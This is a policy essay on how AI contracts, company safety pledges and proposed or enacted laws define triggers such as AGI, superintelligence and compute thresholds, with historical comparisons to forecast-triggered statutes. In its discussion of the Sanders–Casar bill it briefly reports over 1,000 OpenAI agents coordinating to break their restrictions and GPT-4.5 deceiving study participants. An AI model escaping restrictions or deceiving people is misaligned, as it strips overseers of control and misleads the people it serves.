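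The signed agreement, attached to Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), confirms that Amazon had to buy the remaining shares once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed on a stock market, but it does not confirm that AGI was one of those milestones. Amazon blacked out the milestone definition in the public copy on the grounds that it was private and "not material". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) calls it a technological milestone, which could mean AGI or many other things.

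Altman told CNBC (2026) that OpenAI was not making new deals that "stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire took this as a sign that Amazon's deal had no AGI clause, but the remark doesn't rule out the reported condition, under which Amazon's funding would have begun when AGI was reached. Altman's reason was that OpenAI now thought of AGI as "a near term thing", which suggests that a clause the company had been happy to sign in 2019 had become too likely to take effect.

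OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of reaching the milestone, and Amazon had to pay within five more. The published terms include no panel, and a Delaware judge would decide any dispute without a jury. Delay would have favoured Amazon because the obligation expired on 31 December 2028, though a backstop date would have helped OpenAI.

Nobody had to test these terms. *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that Amazon had paid the whole $35 billion by the end of July 2026, although OpenAI had not listed its shares. The agreement let Amazon buy the shares whenever it liked, so the payment is not evidence that OpenAI reached AGI or any other milestone.

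### Promises without a counterparty

Unlike a contract with Microsoft or Amazon, a company's safety promise has no other party to insist that the company keep it. In an early example, OpenAI's charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

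That trigger depends on a forecast, and OpenAI would judge every part of it, including whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help. Few companies consider their competitors more responsible than themselves. OpenAI has continued to compete with all the other leading developers, and nobody outside the company can show that the condition was ever met.

The safety frameworks that AI companies began publishing in 2023 are more specific and follow the if-then pattern that Karnofsky described. One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make or obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied the matching safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It added filters to block dangerous answers about such weapons and tightened security to make the model harder to steal.

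Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model crossed the threshold. It acted on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer do so, although it had not concluded that the model crossed it. In one of its trials, people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. A strict event trigger would have let Anthropic wait for proof while experts argued over what that ratio meant. Because Anthropic treated doubt as enough reason to act, it could not benefit from ambiguity as a developer usually would.

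This case is the best evidence that a capability threshold can change what a company does. But keeping the promise was fairly easy, because the safeguards were ready and Anthropic could release the model on the same day. Anthropic had also written the threshold, run the trials and judged the results itself. It could change the duty too, and earlier that month it had narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by some insiders.

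The most demanding part of the policy was Anthropic's promise to pause the training and release of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company removed this unilateral commitment. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests had been less conclusive than it had hoped, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not achieve the strongest security levels without outside help. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it also removed persuasion from its framework. The revision allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without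 comparable safeguards.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of Anthropic's new policy, told Time magazine that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

Anthropic's point about competitors is serious, but it was just as true in 2023, when the company made the promise. The difference was that a pause had become more likely and more expensive. The AGI clause followed the same course. Two cases with several causes each can't establish a rule, but they suggest that people readily agree to an event trigger while the event seems remote, and try hardest to change it just before it would apply.

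### Who should judge

Microsoft had an interest in questioning a premature declaration by OpenAI. Nobody had the same standing to challenge Anthropic if it decided that a model was safe, and outsiders could only criticise the decision afterwards. An independent judge is therefore more useful if someone with the opposite interest can bring a case, including a case that the developer has stayed silent too long. The October 2025 panel offered no way to bring a case about a developer's silence. It never ruled publicly, so nobody knows whether its members could have resisted pressure from companies as rich as Microsoft and OpenAI.

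Milestones are easier to use in drug contracts than in AI contracts. A licence for a new medicine often includes a payment when a regulator approves it, and the two companies rarely argue about whether that has happened, because an independent agency publishes the decision for its own purposes. No agency certifies AGI, so companies that wanted a clause tied to it had to define it themselves, decide who would judge whether it had been reached, and persuade each other to trust both the definition and the judge.

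These cases don't show that an event trigger in a statute would fail. OpenAI and Microsoft could drop their clause by mutual agreement, and Anthropic could withdraw its promise without anyone's consent. A company can lobby against a statute but cannot repeal it. A law that bound every developer in a country would also address much of Anthropic's complaint about acting alone, though not the part about foreign rivals. Regulators can also demand evidence that a contract partner would never see.

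A bad definition could do more harm in a law than in a contract, because laws are harder to change. The companies replaced an unworkable test within a few years, while a legislature might leave one in force for decades. Amazon hid its milestone from the people it affected, but lawmakers could not, so everyone with money at stake would know which words to challenge.

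## Bills that name AGI or superintelligence

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill that would send people to prison for building superintelligence. OpenAI and Microsoft could rewrite their definition of AGI if it no longer suited them, but a developer charged under this bill would have to argue about the bill's definition of superintelligence in front of a jury.

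### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The sponsors published a short summary of the bill first, then changed the definition of superintelligence before introducing the full text on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) sets out the announced version, and *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the later one. Each version has two tests, and a system that meets either is superintelligent.

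| | Announced on 3 September | Introduced on 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Performance test | Capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or a system that someone can easily modify to have them | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks |
| Disempowerment test | Able to plan and execute "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

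The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

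People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. One reason for such harsh penalties is that a rich company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

The bill, now numbered S. 5493, is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press). It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so the sponsors will probably have to start over with a new bill. Casar already wants a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Some British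 lawmakers also want a ban (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

### Two readings of the same words

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said that AGI has arrived. Neither man was talking about superintelligence, but the announced performance test covered any system that matched people across a broad range of tasks, which is roughly what most people mean by AGI. If Brockman was right, GPT-6 Astra already met the sponsors' definition.

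Suppose two impartial judges apply the announced test to the best systems of late 2026. The first compares AI with an ordinary adult. She notes that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, for over a century the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*. AI systems also forecast almost as well as professionals and complete many software tasks that take a skilled person a day. GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. It needed an adapter, but the sponsors' test includes systems that someone can "easily" modify, and switching on an adapter is easy. She finds that the test is met because mathematics, forecasting, programming and unfamiliar games make a broad range.

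The second judge takes "human cognitive performance" to mean what a competent employee does. He points to the models' poor results on real work at Epoch AI and METR, and to GPT-6.2 Astra's much lower score without the adapter. A mathematician shared the credit for the Riemann proof, so it doesn't show what Claude can do by itself. The judge finds that the models perform brilliantly on problems with checkable answers but poorly on much ordinary work, and he rules that the test is not met.

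Two people can read the bill's wording correctly and still disagree about whether a system qualifies, because the wording doesn't specify which humans to compare it with, which tasks count or how to set up the system. Forecasters' AGI dates are decades apart because of the same gaps.

The September text is stricter because a system must now beat people, not just match them, and must do so in "most" domains or tasks. For example, a hypothetical system might beat people at 45 of 100 tasks, equal them at 20 and lose at 35. The announced test probably covers this system, because it matches or exceeds people on 65 tasks. The September test seems not to cover it, because it beats people on fewer than half.

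But the later test refers to domains *or* tasks. Suppose the list has ten domains of ten tasks each, and the system beats people at six tasks in each of seven domains and at one task in each of the other three. It then wins at 45 of the 100 tasks, which is fewer than half, but it wins at most of the tasks in seven of the ten domains. A prosecutor would count domains, and the defence would count tasks. Whoever drew up the list would have even more influence than either, because splitting "programming" into five domains, or merging five kinds of office work into one, could change the verdict even if the system stayed the same.

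The disempowerment test is closer to what people fear, but nobody can run it, because the only conclusive demonstration that a system can disempower humanity would be a catastrophe. The department would have to infer the ability from partial evidence, such as the incident in July when more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to break their restrictions. That incident also shows why the definition of "system" matters. A thousand agents may do together what no single copy could, and the developer would argue that the law has to judge each copy alone.

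### Warning signs that are already here

The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The ban would cover deployment inside the developer's own company, which proposals that regulate only public release leave out.

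The list includes the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to bypass restrictions and hack into computers, to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The sponsors said in a September press release that today's models can already do the first two, so by their account the bill would outlaw systems already in use.

A developer could still contest that. Reason cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed since an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. If the rate rose from 1 to 2 and the causes simply add up, "mostly" means that AI use contributed between 0.5 and 1 of the increase, and the rate without it would have been between 1 and 1.5. AI use therefore made progress between a third faster and twice as fast. Readers would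 disagree about whether a third faster counts as "greatly".

Reason argues that this hardly matters, because the bill uses the word "automate" without an adverb. But the word's meaning depends on how much of the research process an AI system has to take over. If it has to take over the whole process, no system qualifies while AI companies still need human researchers. If any part is enough, software that tries out thousands of training settings overnight qualifies, and researchers had such software long before ChatGPT.

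The other characteristics can be read just as broadly. GPT-4.5 deceived most participants in a 2025 experiment into thinking it was human, although they had agreed to the game. A poker program deceives people whenever it bluffs. A court would probably reject a case against a poker program on the ground that bluffing at cards could not lead to superintelligence. The court would then be deciding which abilities lead to superintelligence, and AI researchers disagree about that.

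The ban on possession applies the list to many people besides the large developers. Anyone can download the weights of many capable models, and a student who kept one on her laptop would possess a system that can deceive people. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, so he presumably doesn't want to prosecute students, but the bill's wording as reported would let prosecutors decide whether to charge them.

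In practice, the list would probably matter more than the definition of superintelligence. A prosecutor who can prove that a model hacks computers would not need to prove that it surpasses humanity. Courts might never hear the argument over whether AGI has arrived, for much the same reason that they didn't in Musk's case against OpenAI.

### Notice, vagueness and prison

American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it as they please. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court threw out part of a sentencing law that applied to crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had no reliable way to estimate the risk or decide how much was enough. The same objection seems to apply to a bill's reference to a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence.

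The sponsors have a decent answer from the same case. The Court objected mainly that judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime, and it accepted that juries can assess the risk of something a person actually did. Under this bill, a jury would assess a real system and could hear experts describe the tests. That answer works for hacking but less well for "could lead to", because the jury would also have to forecast where an ability leads, and even good forecasters have been badly wrong about AI one year ahead.

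A developer's harder problem is predicting what a model will be able to do. Companies choose the data, computing power and training method, but they discover many of a model's abilities only by testing it afterwards. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Roughly, a person is reckless if she knowingly takes a serious risk without a good reason. This standard protects a developer who is honestly surprised by a model's abilities, but it gives little guidance to one who estimated beforehand how likely those abilities were.

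Suppose a company's own researchers put the chance that a training run will produce a banned characteristic at 5%. That may seem low enough to go ahead. If the company does ten such runs, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one violation is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

so a series of decisions that each look defensible adds up to a programme that looks reckless. A company that makes no estimate has nothing for prosecutors to find, unless courts treat the failure to estimate as reckless too. The statute would need to require the estimate, or it would punish the companies that think hardest about the danger.

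The ban on possession creates a similar problem once training ends. A company has to test its model to learn whether it is illegal, and a positive result would show that the company is already breaking the law. Unless the law protected developers who promptly reported such a model and handed it over, their lawyers would advise them to test as little as possible. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, which suggests that the sponsors expect some developers to come forward.

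Advance approval would help, because a company that had to submit its plans before development could get an answer before it spent the money. Most criminal laws give less notice than that. But the department could predict the result of a training run no better than the company could, so an approved run could still produce a banned system. The law would have to settle whether the approval was a defence.

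Who makes the finding also matters. An official could order a company to destroy a model on evidence that would not persuade a jury beyond reasonable doubt, and the company could not recover the model if a court later acquitted it. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, calls the proposal naive about the complexities of benchmarking and warns that it would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". He was responding to the announcement, before the full text existed, but the later text leaves room for the same abuse. A government could compare a disfavoured company's models with ordinary adults and a favoured company's models with top experts.

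### Banning an outcome or banning the steps

These difficulties all arise because a ban on an outcome doesn't tell people which actions to avoid. An engineer can comply with a rule against giving a model access to its own training code. If the rule instead forbids creating something smarter than humanity, no particular action of hers breaks it until the result appears. By then, if the ban's supporters are right about the danger, punishing her will be of little use.

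The alternative is to name capabilities that are specific enough to test and broad enough to cover the dangerous routes, and to forbid companies to pursue them. Such a law could also make it an offence to reward the forbidden research. A company can have an official policy against that research while paying bonuses for the results, so that its employees take the blame when something goes wrong. To prove the offence, prosecutors could rely on budgets, targets and pay records, and would not have to show what a model could do.

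The sponsors can fairly reply that their list of precursors already follows this approach, and that the broader definition covers routes nobody thought to list. A ban on known steps alone would work only if superintelligence arrived by one of them. A new training method could suddenly make the list useless, just as better language models overturned the forecasts of the early 2020s. For an irreversible danger, the sponsors would prefer a vague law that covers too much to a precise one that misses a route.

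The sponsors can also cite the companies' own commitments. According to a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. The sponsors would argue that if those conditions were clear enough for companies to base promises on, they are clear enough for Congress to use in a law. Casar told reporters that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

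This is a good argument for regulating the companies, but it doesn't justify the vague definition. Each company interpreted its own vague promise, and in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause. When a law defines a crime vaguely, a prosecutor decides what it covers.

The better compromise is to keep the broad definition for civil purposes, such as requiring a licence or stopping a training run, and to reserve prison for specific acts: training without approval, hiding test results, or ignoring an order to stop. Developers would know whether they had done any of these. The broad definition would still cover a system built in an unexpected way, and a mistaken finding would delay a company and cost it money, but no one would go to prison for it.

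Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2025 statement. Aguirre's wording would let developers build systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only if they could "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had enough control. No one would have to establish that superintelligence existed. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, who knows most about the system and would have to wait while people argued about the evidence.

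Aguirre's text lets developers keep building tools "significantly below the current frontier" in software development, hacking and autonomy, but the meaning of "current" is open to dispute. The threshold is fixed if the word refers to the frontier on the day the rule takes effect. If it refers to the frontier at any given time, the threshold rises with every system the authority approves, and a model that needed a full safety case in 2027 might need none in 2030.

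### How the restrictions would end

A milestone can also determine when a restriction ends. The proposals differ widely on this, partly because their drafters trust different people to decide when to lift it.

| Restriction | When it would end | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition in the 2025 statement | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | The statement names nobody |
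| Data centre moratorium | Congress passes the required laws and expressly ends it | Congress |
| Pause on advanced AI | The new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules | Probably the department, subject to the courts |
| Ban on superintelligence | Never, unless Congress repeals it | Congress |
| Aguirre's wording | A developer proves that its system is under control | An independent authority |

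The "broad scientific consensus" in the 2025 statement has to be that developers *will* build superintelligence safely and controllably. Scientists would therefore have to agree on a forecast before there was any superintelligence to study, and their consensus would have the same weaknesses as the expert surveys. The result would depend on whether the sample included AI companies' employees, who know the most and have the most to gain, and on whether respondents were asked for a yes or no or for a probability. If 80% of researchers thought the project safe, and each of them meant a 90% chance of success, some people would call that a consensus even though those researchers saw a one in ten chance of disaster.

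A president could manipulate how long the pause on advanced AI lasts, even though its end depends on staffing and rules, which are ordinary administrative matters. Government departments are seldom fully staffed. A president who wanted the pause to continue could leave posts empty, and one who wanted it to end could fill them quickly and publish a page of rules. In the first case, the companies would sue over whether the department was ready, and in the second, the pause's supporters would sue over whether the rules were clear. A backstop date would limit a president's ability to prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, but it would also end the pause whether or not anyone was ready.

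The data centre moratorium, which Sanders introduced in the Senate in March as S. 4214, has the firmest end condition. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, presents it as a way to make time for public debate. Under the draft text, the laws that end the moratorium must "ensure", among other things, that AI's economic gains benefit workers and that new data centres don't raise anyone's electricity bills. Economists could argue for years about whether any law had achieved that, but the argument would have little legal effect. A later Congress can end the moratorium on whatever terms it likes, and if it passed every law on the list without including a sentence that ends the moratorium, construction would still be illegal.

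The same draft reintroduces a vague condition in another clause. Sanders would forbid exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without laws "comparable" to those on the list. The Secretary of Commerce, rather than Congress, would have to judge this country by country, and an exporter could dispute every decision.

The moratorium's scope is mostly measurable. One definition of an AI data centre requires a power capacity above 20 megawatts and either liquid cooling or the equipment to supply 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. The other covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", but the draft doesn't give a number for that.

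### A definition that starts a study

A year before Sanders and Casar, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, as co-sponsor. The bill would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. Its definition of superintelligence combines long-term autonomous operation with superhuman cognitive performance, according to a summary by the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee the same day. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no later action.

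The two judges would also disagree about "superhuman cognitive performance", but the consequences would be smaller. Evaluators who wrongly suspect that a model is close to superintelligence spend some weeks testing a harmless system, whereas a court that makes the same mistake under the Sanders–Casar bill may dissolve a company and send its engineers to prison. A loose definition can even be useful in a duty to study, since evaluators will look at borderline cases that a strict one would exclude. Congress could also learn from the tests whether anyone can measure the capabilities that a later ban would name.

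The Hawley–Blumenthal bill calls a system "advanced" if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. A developer can calculate that figure before training begins, so it would know whether the evaluation programme applied to its systems. But a duty to study systems is a weak defence if the danger arrives suddenly, and Sanders and Casar would object that evaluators might spend their time describing a system that somebody should have stopped.

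## Laws that use measurable thresholds or official forecasts

The European Union, California and New York have passed AI laws that depend on training compute, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill also uses. Laws that use this measure don't require anyone to decide whether a system matches human abilities.

### Three compute thresholds

| Law | Threshold | Duties above it | Who can change the number |
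|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states object |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, plus $500 million in yearly revenue for most duties | Publish a report with each new model; larger companies must also publish and follow a safety framework | The legislature, with yearly advice from the state's Department of Technology |
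| New York's RAISE Act | The same two figures | Similar duties, plus reporting serious incidents within 72 hours; larger companies must also register and pay a fee | The legislature, with yearly advice from a new state office from 2028 |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", but its developer can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if it finds the model capable enough. California and New York instead put their compute thresholds in the definition of a "frontier model", so their laws don't cover a model trained with less compute, even if it is dangerous.

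In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for lawmakers, Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) explain that the EU's approach was meant to capture specific major AI companies. They compare it with the EU's rules for online platforms, which impose extra duties on those with more than 45 million monthly users.

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most of the California law's obligations apply only to companies that also pass the revenue test. Developers must explain whether and how they manage risks that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The law sets no particular safety standard, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly.

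New York changed its measure before the law took effect. The version the governor signed in December 2025 used computing costs to decide which developers to cover, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), but lawmakers had already agreed to replace this with the revenue test. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

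### The forecast inside the number

These thresholds rest on a forecast that compute will keep tracking dangerous abilities. Suppose drafters choose 10²⁶ operations because models of that size have just shown a dangerous ability. If better methods let developers get the same ability from a third of the compute each year, then after t years it needs

10²⁶ / 3ᵗ operations

or about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. New models with the ability could escape the two state laws almost immediately, and the EU's presumption early in the third year. The rate is invented, but any steady improvement eventually has the same effect.

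Whether this matters depends on the law's purpose. The companies with the best methods usually also have the most compute, so a fixed threshold may keep covering whoever reaches a new ability first, but it will not keep covering everyone who reaches it later. An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, uses the same 10²⁶ figure. Its findings acknowledge this limit, stating that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

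Falling prices cause the opposite problem. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. If the price falls by 30% a year, the same run costs about $23 million five years later. Many more developers could then afford to cross the threshold, including some with models far behind the best. With a threshold in dollars, like New York's original one, developers could train larger models each year without crossing it, because the same money would buy more computation.

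The revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier duties, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up that raised $2 billion, trained one of the world's most capable models and sold nothing would have to publish only the basic report on the model. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue rose from $120 million in 2026 to $580 million in 2027, roughly the growth rate of the leading AI companies in 2025, would not count as large until January 2028.

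Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training run. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closes a loophole by counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it does not count the compute the model uses to answer questions. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games varied widely with its setup and reasoning effort, although its training compute did not change.

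The New York definition also does not mention distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers. The small model can have much of the larger one's ability but take a fraction of the compute to train. In the EU, the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A modification that uses much less compute could still add a dangerous skill.

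Regular updates would help with most of this, and the EU can make them fastest. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold itself, and the Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but lawmakers would then have to pass a bill. If that took a year, the ability in the example would need a third as much compute by the time the new threshold applied.

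Congress can leave such updates to a federal agency by expressly authorising it to set a number. A federal compute threshold could therefore be adjustable if its drafters said so plainly. Adams and colleagues argue in their handbook that a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, prevents Congress from doing this, but that overstates the decision, which stopped courts from deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

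### The EU's attempt to wait for standards

The EU also considered an event trigger for the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" systems. These systems include AI for hiring, education and border control, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and toys. The Act originally set fixed starting dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products. The EU chose those dates on the assumption that technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, would be ready in time, but the standards were late.

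In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed that the rules apply to the listed uses six months after the Commission confirmed that enough support for compliance was available, and to products twelve months after. Without that confirmation, the rules would still apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The trigger could therefore only make the rules start earlier than the backstop dates. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 February 2027 that the support was ready, the rules for hiring systems would have started on 1 August, four months before the backstop. If it had confirmed this after 2 June, they would still have started on the backstop date.

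Deciding whether standards exist is much easier than deciding whether AGI does, but the proposal still left room for argument. The necessary support "may include" formal standards, common specifications or the Commission's own guidelines. The Commission could have written guidelines, declared them sufficient and started the countdown. Companies also help write European standards, so some of the drafters would have worked for firms that benefited from delay.

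The member states and the Parliament both rejected the trigger and kept its backstop dates as the new starting dates. The member states settled on fixed dates on 13 March and two parliamentary committees did so five days later, according to Niestadt's *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* reports that the committees wanted "predictability and legal certainty" and voted for their position by 101 to 9. In government comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland had called fixed extensions essential for legal certainty.

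The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to missing standards and to member states that were slow to set up their national authorities. It directs the Commission to have the supporting measures ready "in due time". According to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original rules would have applied. If the negotiations had taken a week longer, companies would have faced legal duties without the standards that explain how to meet them.

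Fixed dates were probably the better choice. The trigger could have saved at most a few months, and it would have left every company unsure when to finish its preparations. But the new dates, like the old ones, depend on a forecast that the standards will be ready. If that forecast is wrong again, lawmakers will have to pass another amendment or let the rules start without the standards.

A known date also lets companies time their sales to avoid the rules. Under the amended law, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change. A manufacturer with a product nearly ready in November 2027 therefore has a strong reason to sell one unit quickly.

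### Three older laws that ran on forecasts

None of these AI laws makes a duty depend on an official forecast, but American lawmakers have tried that with budget deficits, health spending and fuel.

The Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act of 1985 set yearly targets for the federal deficit that fell to zero in 1991. Shortly before each financial year, officials projected the coming deficit. If the projection was more than $10 billion over the target, automatic spending cuts had to close the gap. Half the cuts would come from defence and half from other programmes, though Congress exempted many, including public pensions.

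The law originally gave the final say over the projection to the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office. The Supreme Court struck down that provision in 1986 because an official whom Congress can remove cannot control how the president carries out a law. Congress responded in 1987 by giving the job to the president's budget office. It also raised the deficit targets and moved the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993.

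| Financial year | Original target | Revised target | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $172 billion | – | $221 billion |
| 1987 | $144 billion | – | $150 billion |
| 1988 | $108 billion | $144 billion | $155 billion |
| 1989 | $72 billion | $136 billion | $153 billion |
| 1990 | $36 billion | $100 billion | $221 billion |
| 1991 | $0 | $64 billion | $269 billion |

The government missed the target every year. The law's main flaw was that compliance was judged by the projected deficit and never checked against the actual one. A government could lower the projection by $20 billion by cutting spending, or by assuming faster growth and lower interest rates. If those assumptions proved wrong, the law required no further cuts. Congress also found other ways to meet the targets on paper, such as moving a military payday into a different financial year.

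Optimistic forecasts explain only part of the gap. The government also had to rescue hundreds of failed savings banks, and a recession began in 1990. By then the automatic cuts needed to meet the next target were so large that neither party would accept them. Congress replaced the system with caps on annual spending and a rule that new laws must pay for themselves. Both still required estimates, but they held Congress responsible for its own decisions rather than for the state of the economy.

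Congress created the Independent Payment Advisory Board in 2010 to limit spending on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The board had a better forecaster in Medicare's chief actuary, a career official who would project each year how fast spending per patient would grow. If the projection exceeded a target set by a formula in the statute, the board had to propose savings, which would take effect automatically unless Congress replaced them with equivalent ones.

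Spending grew slowly, and the actuary's projection never exceeded the target. In 2016 Medicare's trustees expected the trigger to operate for the first time in 2017, but a year later they moved that date to 2021. No president appointed a member to the board, and Congress abolished it in February 2018.

There is little sign that anyone manipulated the actuary's numbers. The board failed because doctors' groups, drug companies and members of both parties objected to automatic cuts by unelected officials. Like the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft, the trigger was removed before it required anyone to act. But Congress repealed it just after the date it was expected to operate had moved later, so this case doesn't support the idea that people try hardest to change a trigger when it is about to operate.

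The third law concerned cellulosic biofuel, which is made from materials such as straw and wood. In 2007 Congress required refiners to use rising amounts of it, including 500 million gallons in 2012. Because the industry might not grow that fast, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to project each year's production and lower the requirement to match.

The agency projected several million gallons for both 2010 and 2011, but producers made none that qualified. It projected 8.65 million gallons for 2012. Refiners had to buy government credits in place of the missing fuel, and their trade association sued.

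In *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA* (2013), a federal appeals court threw out the EPA's 2012 forecast of cellulosic fuel production. The agency had admitted that it was trying to encourage the industry as well as predict its output. The court held that Congress had asked for a prediction of what would happen, so the agency had to aim for accuracy without favoring a high or low estimate. The court also criticized the agency's policy for fining the fuel producers' customers when the producers fell short.

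The ruling made the agency neutral in principle, but its next projection was far too high. It projected 6 million gallons for 2013, producers made about 0.8 million, and the agency had to lower the requirement afterwards. Allowing such a correction is a useful feature that the deficit law lacked.

### What happens when a forecast has legal force

The government cared about the consequences of both forecasts, which gave the deficit forecasters a reason to aim low and the biofuel forecasters a reason to aim high. A law triggered by an AI forecast would create the same pressure. Suppose Part 3, the inspection law in the Linden example, costs developers $200 million a year and takes effect once the Technology Office's forecast passes 50%. If the Office believes the chance is 52%, persuading it to publish 49% would save developers $200 million until the next report.

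Scoring the Office's accuracy would hardly discourage this. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for stating 49% when the true chance is 52% is

(0.49 − 0.52)² = 0.0009

which nobody could detect in its record. The Office would not even have to lie, since two honest forecasters could easily differ by three points.

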